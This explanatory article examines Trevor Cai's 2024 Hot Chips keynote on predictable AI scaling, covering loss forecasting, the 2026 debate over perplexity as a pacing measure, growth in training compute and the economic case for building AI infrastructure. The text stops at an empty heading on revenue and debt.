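# Trevor Cai's 2024 Hot Chips Keynote on Predictable Scaling and AI Infrastructure

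## What was the keynote, and who gave it?

Trevor Cai of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the keynote *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure* on Monday 26 August 2024 at Hot Chips, an annual chip engineering conference at Stanford University. Cai argued that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, and that this predictability justifies building far more AI hardware. Cai also argued that chip makers should design that hardware to survive failures and make good use of limited electric power.

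The Hot Chips (2024) programme scheduled Cai's talk from 2:15 to 3:15 p.m., with Ralph Wittig as chair. It was the first of two keynotes, and Victor Peng of the chip maker AMD gave the second the next day. NVIDIA (2024), the leading maker of AI chips, described the event as a conference for processor and system architects from industry and academia. NVIDIA's engineers spoke right after Cai, followed that afternoon by speakers from SambaNova, Intel, AMD, Broadcom and FuriosaAI. Nearly all of them presented accelerators, the chips (most often GPUs) that do the arithmetic for AI.

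OpenAI came as a buyer of such chips. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, covered the talk live in *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure* (2024), and its reporter was pleased to hear a big customer explain its needs. Two years later, at Hot Chips 2026, three OpenAI speakers presented Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI built with Broadcom for inference (running a trained model to answer requests), according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

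Cai had worked both on large models and on the machines that train them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Cai as "throughput lead" for pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of making a model. Throughput is the rate at which a cluster (many accelerators on one network, working on a single job) gets through its training data. Cai was also execution lead for vision, the work that let GPT-4 take in images. The report also credits Cai with helping to build the distributed training software, check the hardware for errors during the vision work, and watch over the training runs, which OpenAI called "babysitting". Anyone with those jobs would have dealt with failing hardware first-hand, so the keynote's slides on reliability have some weight as testimony, even though they contain almost no data.

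The OpenAI engineer who gave the keynote at Stanford very likely also co-wrote *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a standard work on how to allocate a training budget, though Cai did not cite it on the slides. The paper, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, is usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. It lists a Trevor Cai as fifth author, and its conference version gives the authors' affiliation as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The entry for Trevor Cai in an online bibliography of computer science includes both the keynote and the Chinchilla paper, along with DeepMind's paper on an earlier model, Gopher, and another study of scaling laws. Such bibliographies can merge two people who share a name, so the entry is not proof, but the subjects match closely.

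### How a large language model is made

Cai's third slide, "The What and How of ChatGPT", covers the whole process in six lines. ServeTheHome's reporter skipped it, assuming readers already knew the material. Readers who don't know it will find the rest of the talk hard to follow without the slide.

The process starts with a dataset of text, code, images, audio and mathematics. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training the model reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program then looks at the token that did come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. In its usual form it is

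L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that really occurred. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. At one tenth the loss is about 2.30. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary writing, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

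The model is a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training adjusts by stochastic gradient descent (the "SGD" on Cai's slide). For each small random batch of text, the program works out whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, then changes them all slightly.

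Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters (in the formula for the loss, it was the number of tokens) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is there because, for each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. A single accelerator that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take almost 19 years to do that, so developers use clusters.

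Under the formula, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They found that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the number of tokens. The survey puts the rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per parameter. Most large models of the time were trained on far fewer. To test the rule, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, with the same compute but four times as much data. Chinchilla performed better and was also cheaper to run. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of inference, so developers have since moved away from it. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on much more text than the rule prescribes.

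Cai's slide describes the cluster's workload as synchronous training with "many forms of data and model parallelism". In data parallelism, copies of the model work on different parts of the same batch. In model parallelism, several accelerators split one copy because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. At the end of each step, the accelerators combine their corrections, and none starts the next step until all have finished. One slow or broken part can therefore hold up thousands of working ones. Working in lockstep also makes the accelerators' power draw rise and fall together. Most of Cai's later requests to hardware makers stem from this arrangement.

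After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools. The method on Cai's slide is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this stage, found that both versions did equally well on average, and concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. On that evidence, it was reasonable for Cai to concentrate on the compute used in pre-training, and post-training hardly appears in the remaining slides.

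### The argument, step by step

The talk depends on the idea that predicting the next word is worth doing. Cai's first evidence was a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict product reviews one character at a time. The training data didn't label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but the researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment and used it to help set a new record in sentiment analysis. Cai concluded that to predict text well, a model has to capture whatever process produced it, and that for the text of the internet, that process is the world. On his slide, Cai called this idea "grandiose" and defended it by citing Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory in which predictions draw on every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight given to shorter programs. The theory assumes unlimited computing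 power. It can explain why good prediction and understanding might go together, but it doesn't measure how far any real model has got.

From there the argument runs in four steps:

1. Bigger models have been better. Cai went through OpenAI's own series, from GPT-1 in 2018, which needed separate tuning for each task, to GPT-4 in 2023, whose new behaviour the slide describes as "actually being useful". An example from the GPT-4 report showed the model solving a physics problem that combined a French text with a diagram.
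2. The improvement is predictable. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs, and Cai marked this point with three exclamation marks in the recap.
3. More compute is therefore worth buying, for training and also for inference.
4. Hardware on that scale has to suit mass deployment, which means that it must cope with constant failures and a limited power supply.

The steps are not equally secure. Measurements can support the first two, but the third also requires a judgement about what a better model is worth to the people who pay for it, which a curve of falling loss does not show. Cai tried to support that judgement with figures on the growth of compute and historical comparisons to solar power and Moore's law. The fourth step depends less on the others than its position suggests, since the owner of a large cluster wants reliable parts that are quick to repair whether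 or not the next cluster is bigger.

Judging by the slides, Cai spent most of the talk on scaling and the demand for infrastructure. Of the 27 slides, ten deal with the first and nine with the second. Only five, including a title slide, cover hardware design, the audience's own field.

Cai's closing slide has four takeaways. The predictable gains from scale give developers reason to expand their training compute quickly. Bringing AI to the world will take an enormous buildout of infrastructure. Hardware makers should design for mass deployment. Finally, performance is only one of many requirements. ServeTheHome's reporter picked out this last point but changed it slightly, remarking that performance was just one of the four points on the slide. Cai's wording is a stronger message for chip designers, because it means that customers need many things from a chip besides speed.

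Networking has no slide of its own, which is surprising in a talk about clusters, but it comes up in the discussion of failures. Cai noted that the optics alone, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between machines, fail every few minutes somewhere in a large cluster. In his slides, he also asked that a connection that keeps dropping and recovering not disturb the ports next to it, and that software be able to catch a failed write on the scale-up network, the very fast links within a small group of accelerators, and carry on. The slides don't cover how much bandwidth OpenAI wanted or how it would have liked to lay out a network, although several companies at the conference were presenting networking products.

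### What record survives

The slides are the best evidence of what Cai presented, although slides leave out most of what a speaker says, and several of these consist of a heading and a chart. They are on the conference's website, with the word "Confidential" still on every page. IEEE (2024), the engineering society that published the proceedings, lists the keynote as the last item.

ServeTheHome's live report fills some of these gaps. One slide is headed "Inference Demand is Driven By Intelligence", but the more specific statement that most inference compute goes to the top models is the reporter's paraphrase. The report never names Cai and attributes everything to OpenAI. The reporter was typing during the talk and asked readers to excuse mistakes, and the figures need checking. For example, ServeTheHome put GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, at around 90%,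 but OpenAI's own report gives 86.4%.

*Hot Chips 2024* (Irrational Analysis, 2024) is a third account, by a listener in the hall. The newsletter's writer, who follows chip engineering closely and discloses heavy investments in the semiconductor industry, praised the technical part of the talk and attacked the economic part. The account is useful for showing how the audience received the talk, but it is too opinionated to serve as a neutral summary.

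A recording of the keynote should exist, since according to the welcome slides of Hot Chips (2024), the organisers planned to stream and record the sessions, take questions after each talk, and run a separate online channel for questions to Cai. Diamant and van de Waerdt (2024), in *Hot Chips 2024 Closing Remarks*, promised to make slides and videos public late that year, and said that the online discussions would stay up for only about 90 days. Searches have found no public video or transcript of the keynote. This matters most for the questions at the end, because Irrational Analysis reports that someone in the audience asked about the return on all this investment, but does not report Cai's answer.

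## How well can the results of a larger training run be predicted?

Cai's case for scaling rests on the claim that a model must learn about the world to predict text well. His slides used the sentiment neuron as the example. Pleased and annoyed customers choose different words, so a network that tracks their mood predicts the next character better. The experiment is good evidence that prediction alone can produce a useful concept, but it covers only one concept in one narrow kind of writing. Cai's conclusion about the whole internet goes far beyond that evidence.

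The next slide is titled "Prediction is Compression", and the equivalence is exact. A coding scheme can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file, which is possible only by using regularities in the text. OpenAI still holds this view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

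Cai's theoretical support comes from Solomonoff induction, which describes an ideal predictor that gives each possible program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If some program generates the text, and the shortest such program is K bits long, then even over an endless stream of text the ideal predictor's total loss is at most K × ln 2 higher, in the units of the loss formula, than that of someone who knew the program all along. But the theory doesn't include parameters, training compute or gradient descent, so developers have to measure whether ten times the compute will cut a transformer's loss by 1% or by 50%.

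### The GPT-4 forecasts

Cai took the measurements from the GPT-4 report. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI did its tuning on small models and needed to know that the results would carry over. To check, it fitted a scaling law to the small runs:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer adds. The rest, aC^b, is the reducible loss. The exponent b is negative, so the reducible loss shrinks as C grows, and it shrinks faster the further b is below zero. The constant a sets the scale of the reducible loss. OpenAI's plot measures compute in units of GPT-4's own run, so C = 1 for GPT-4 and a is GPT-4's reducible loss.

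The small runs used the same training methods as GPT-4 and at most 1/10,000 of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the big run started and used none of its partial results. It measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The code supplied plenty of tokens, and loss on it was less noisy than other measures. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". Making the forecast before the result was known is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards. But OpenAI published a plot instead of a numerical error and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

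The second forecast was about HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Because of the logarithm, going from 1% to 2% on a hard problem counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on an easy one, so easy problems do not dominate the average. ServeTheHome's reporter also noted this point from the talk.

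The small runs used for this forecast had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The method needs every model to solve every included problem at least once in many tries, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. OpenAI's plot, which Cai reused, shows only the third-easiest group. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

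The exclusions matter more than the miss because the method worked on problems that much smaller models could already solve sometimes, whereas a new ability would show up first on the problems that OpenAI left out. OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

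Even a forecast of loss depends on careful experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried when tuning each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. They also note that the Chinchilla result contradicted a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, which had advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method, including how the researchers tuned their small models. Loss follows a predictable curve when a developer trains models well at every size, and OpenAI described building the software and methods for that as a large part of the GPT-4 project.

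### What a straight line hides

In a hypothetical example of how slowly such a curve falls, b is −0.05, the irreducible loss is 0.5, and the first run has a reducible loss of 1.

| Compute, relative to the first run | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 3%, because 2^(−0.05) is about 0.97. Using 10,000 times the compute cuts the loss by about 37%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

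A log-log plot makes this look much better. Taking logarithms of the scaling law gives log(L − c) = log a + b log C, which is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width on the plot, but requires ten times as much extra compute as the one before. In the example, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000.

Cai's slide "What Log-Log Plots Obscure" has no text besides its heading and a credit for its chart to a 2024 paper by Owen on the predictability of benchmark scores. Cai may have meant that the plots hide how fast the cost of further improvement rises. ServeTheHome's paraphrase suggests a reading more favourable to scaling, that the plots hide how much ability a small fall in loss can bring. The reporter described the chart as showing the MMLU test and wrote that GPT-4 was already close to the top "because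 of logarithmic progress". GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5, on questions where blind guessing gets about 25%. Both readings are mathematically correct, and both matter to a hardware buyer, because the cost of each further step grows enormously but the value of a step doesn't have to shrink in proportion to the loss.

### From loss to useful ability

In his recap, Cai calls the returns to scale "predictable and extrapolative". The GPT-4 result supports this claim for loss, but the evidence is much weaker for particular tasks.

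Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified one reason benchmark scores are hard to predict, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. More training usually raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer. But a multiple-choice test marks the model right only if that probability is higher than the probability of every wrong option, and training changes those probabilities too. If the right answer goes from 10% to 20% while a wrong one goes from 5% to 30%, the model has improved at predicting the right answer but now gets the question wrong. On a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers measured the right answer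 only against the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A smooth fall in loss does not always bring smooth progress on a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close linear fit between loss and task score, after a simple transformation of the loss, in 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, switching from ordinary web text to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

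The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, so it is not the odds that any given forecast will work. Some failures may come from how the experiments were set up. When the team compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, one reading-comprehension test showed a trend in the first study but seemed to show none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. None of the 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution, the ability OpenAI had tested with HumanEval.

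Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, filled that gap with a formula based on the one in the GPT-4 report. They tested open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems. They hid the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict its pass rate from the others. Forecasts based on compute alone were reliable for the school problems only if the other runs included one with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. OpenAI had forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute. Its careful choice of problems and consistent training methods may explain why it could forecast further, but its success looks better than typical.

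*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) improved on these results by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast other models' test scores. NeuNeu takes as input the probabilities that a model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, which the usual method averages into one loss. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. Much of the usual method's error therefore comes from averaging away information in the token probabilities. But NeuNeu also uses the model's scores over the first 20% of the training run, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run. A company deciding whether to build a cluster needs a forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4, which used only much smaller runs.

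Lourie and colleagues (2026) credit Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) with showing that models trained on the same data reach the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, settings, design or tokeniser (the software that cuts text into tokens). Lourie and colleagues assume this result without retesting it. It helps explain how a forecast can work within one project, where the developer controls the data, but it is much less useful across generations of models or between companies, since their training data differ. Even where the result holds, someone still has to find out which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached before.

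### The dispute over perplexity in 2026

The link between loss and ability became a safety policy question on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models. He proposed that AI companies compare their progress by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Most of the debate uses the loss itself, under the name "log-perplexity".

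OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's own code, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Although their losses differ by only 0.08, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures favour the optimistic reading of Cai's slide, but they do not show that anyone could have forecast the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as quoted by the blogger thezvi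 (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The losses also fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain fitted a decline of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so the faster decline is not necessarily a break in the scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which a test of L(C) requires. A forum user, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within months. If so, loss could have followed compute closely all along, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the compute figures.

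Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude, replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan objected to using it for limits. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to pass a given limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists three objections: perplexity does not correlate well with the full range of a model's abilities, companies can game it, and a limit on it could push them towards post-training. Pachocki had similarly complained that ordinary benchmarks were open to interpretation and gaming. Anthropic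 prefers to use several measures together.

Comparing losses between companies is harder still. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each company measures loss on its own code, so their scales do not match. The tokeniser also affects the loss. One that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token without making the model worse. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Measuring loss per character on a common test text would solve much of the problem, but it would not address Kaplan's first objection.

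### What reinforcement learning does to the forecast

In his talk, Cai mentioned reinforcement learning only as the step that turns a trained model into an assistant. The following month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good results, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Pre-training loss is measured before this stage, so it cannot reflect the resulting improvement.

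Kaplan's figures show how large the gain can be. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with the later model o3, which scores 149 at roughly the same loss. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4o's loss would not have predicted these differences. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pre-training.

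The change was already under way when Cai spoke. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it. Developers can still use a pre-training forecast to predict how strong a model will be before reinforcement learning, but in 2024 such a forecast would probably have led them to underestimate the finished model.

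In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a corresponding change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, in a note that METR reviewed less strictly than its full reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as written-out reasoning, to reach a better answer. Progress in that skill could raise test scores while loss hardly moves, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time. If the researchers are right, forecasting a finished model's performance requires estimating both this skill and the loss, and the curve that Cai showed in 2024 predicts only the loss.

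## Does predictable scaling justify building far more computing capacity?

A developer with a good forecast of loss knows roughly what a training run will produce, but still has to decide whether the result is worth the price. Cai made the economic case on a slide headed "The Bull Case for AI Compute". Its three points are that compute scaling has been predictable and looks set to continue, that intelligence drives demand for inference, and that technology and economics are ripe for scale this decade. ServeTheHome paraphrased Cai as saying that the world needs more AI infrastructure than is planned.

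### The growth of training compute

Cai's main chart came from Sevilla and Roldán's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), a study for Epoch AI. They counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Training compute for these models grew by a factor of about 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018, and the study's preferred estimate for the years since is a factor of 4.2 a year. Irrational Analysis reports that Cai's slides showed the annual growth factor falling from 6.7 to 4.2.

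The slowdown matters because growth compounds. Over five years, growth of 6.7 times a year multiplies compute by about 13,500, while growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies it by about 1,300. Anyone who planned chip supply in 2018 by extending the old trend would have expected about ten times too much compute by 2023. The study's 90% range for the later rate, 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, also makes planning hard, because over five years it spans growth of about 600 to 2,800 times.

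Irrational Analysis asked how Cai could extrapolate a line that had already bent. The objection confuses two curves. The scaling law relates loss to compute, and it can hold however much companies spend. The compute trend depends on how much they choose to spend and what chips they can get, so it can slow without weakening the scaling law. But the first point of Cai's bull case was about the compute trend, and the objection to that point is fair.

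Nobody has established why growth slowed. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's explanation was that developers had used up the easy gains by 2018. Epoch AI similarly suggested that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. It was not confident in this explanation or in the exact rates. Including two Go-playing systems that used unusual amounts of compute lowers the recent rate to 3.3.

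The trend has still been a decent guide. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and applied growth of 4 to 5 times a year. This projects 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest model of March 2023, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A forecaster in 2020 would have found this projection harder to make, because growth rates calculated from data before GPT-3 ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models were included.

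Training compute has continued to grow since the keynote. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. There is less evidence after early 2025 because companies have disclosed little about their newest models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times as many as GPT-4.

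Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and frontier models may reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will have to add chips faster to keep up the pace. In August 2024, the month of the keynote, Epoch AI judged that growth of 4 times a year was technically feasible until 2030, which would allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, but that this would happen only if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

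### Do better models create demand?

The second point of the bull case matters most to chip makers, because a company trains a model once but runs it for every request. Cai supported this point with a chart and, according to ServeTheHome, by observing that most inference compute goes to the top models.

Even if that is right, it does not show that customers prefer the top models. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a larger model uses more compute for the same amount of text. If a large model needs ten times as much compute per token as a small one and handles 20% of the tokens, it still uses 71% of their combined compute. Tokens or revenue would be a better measure of what customers want.

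Customers may still have a reason to pay for the best model. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar argues that they should consider the cost of a successful result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking them. If a cheap model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $5 on average. A model that charges $3 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33 per success. But once a small model can do a job reliably, the same reasoning favours the small model, as Friar accepted. OpenAI had just cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80%, so it would have to sell five times as many of that model's tokens to earn the same revenue.

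In a keynote a year after Cai's talk, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, described another source of demand for computing. According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, Ho expected AI agents to work in the background for days, even when nobody was typing. Unlike chatbot use, their work isn't limited by how much text a person can read.

Demand did grow enormously, so Cai was right on this point, at least for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for frontier models surged, especially for coding and agents. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Rents were falling when Cai spoke. A one-year rental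 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, went from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Rents usually fall as better chips arrive, so the rise in 2026 is good evidence that buyers wanted more capacity than the industry had installed.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, people willing to pay will bid up the price of frontier models while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones, so a shortage need not favour the top models for everyone.

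At Anthropic, most compute spending in 2025 went to research and training rather than inference, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Research and training spending depends on what a company expects from its future models, so it can fall quickly if investors lose confidence, even while customers keep sending requests.

### Solar panels and Moore's law

Cai illustrated the third point with two charts, both headed "Sometimes lines really do go up". The first, credited to Hoekstra (2018), compares the growth of solar power with forecasts by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. The forecasts were repeatedly too low.

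Cai's two examples are a fair warning against trusting experts who expect a boom to end, but they are not evidence about AI. Both trends are famous for having continued, and estimating how often rising trends continue would require a sample that includes ones that stopped. Cai concedes this by using the word "sometimes" in the heading.

Irrational Analysis used the solar example to reach the opposite conclusion for investors. In its account, the forecasters missed the growth because they did not foresee that Chinese state policy would encourage manufacturers to expand far beyond what was profitable and sell panels below cost. Solar grew, but the companies that built the factories lost money. If AI followed the same course, computing would be plentiful and cheap, and the owners of the data centres would take the losses. This is the better of the newsletter's two rebuttals because it does not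 depend on disputing Cai's chart.

The second chart, credited to Roser and Ritchie (2020), shows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for around 50 years, longer than many people had thought possible. Irrational Analysis replied that Moore's law was always an economic law. Chip makers could afford new factories because customers wanted each new generation of chips. But the newest generations had become too expensive for many products, so although transistors may keep shrinking, fewer customers benefit from paying for smaller ones.

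Both analogies also involve much slower growth than that of training compute. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 study, solar capacity grew about 1.5 times a year in the 2000s, or about eightfold in five years. Moore's law multiplies the number of transistors by about 34 million in fifty years. Training compute growing 4.2 times a year increases by the same factor in about 12 years, so it will reach the limits of money and materials much sooner.

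AI scaling also differs from Moore's law in cost. Moore's law made each transistor cheaper, so customers could buy more computing for the same money. The performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen, by about 49% a year since 2023. But training compute is growing so much faster that the cost of training is rising by a factor of 3.5 each year, according to *Trends in AI*. Developers can keep to the trend only if their funding grows several-fold each year.

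### How listeners judged the economics

ServeTheHome's reporter welcomed hearing from a large customer and was impressed by the scale. The reporter estimated that the big AI clusters of the time roughly matched the top three or four systems on the Top500 supercomputer list combined.

The article's only commenter was annoyed by the call for a massive buildout, complaining that AI companies expected everyone else to do the building and wanted performance no matter how much power it took. The commenter compared this to the era of the Pentium 4, an Intel processor of the early 2000s known for being designed for speed despite the extra heat, and predicted a return to efficiency.

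The complaint about efficiency is a little unfair to Cai, who asked for better use of limited power on one of his last slides. OpenAI's later Jalapeño chip also processed more tokens per kilowatt at its peak than the commercial systems it was compared with, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026). But Friar did not expect this to reduce the need for hardware. She cited the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology becomes worth using for so many more things that total consumption rises. If the compute needed per task halves, total compute rises only if customers run more than twice as many tasks.

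Other listeners were more interested in money than in power. Anastasia of the newsletter Anastasi In Tech, who attended in person, repeated Cai's four takeaways with approval and, like ServeTheHome, stressed that performance was only one of them. Someone who had followed the conference online shared her summary on SemiWiki (2024), a chip industry forum. The poster agreed with it but worried that the buildout cost far more than current AI business models could earn, and expected some winners and far more losers.

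The newsletter Irrational Analysis gave the harshest response. Its writer put the talk in a category of its own, "Terrifying", and praised the engineering but compared listening to the economic part to watching a bubble inflate. The writer feared that the data centres would produce only ten similar chatbots without meaningful demand, leaving a huge surplus of computing power. It also seemed a bad sign to the writer that engineers at a technical conference were asking about return on investment, though it is at least as natural to read the question as healthy doubt.

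That fear has not come true so far. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users by July 2026. But the newsletter, subtitled "Bubble gets bigger", did not predict a quick collapse. It named OpenAI the private winner of the conference and expected it to raise money at a valuation of $100–125 billion. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A tenfold rise in valuation fits both Cai's view and the newsletter's, so revenue and costs are a better test.

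### Revenue, losses and debt

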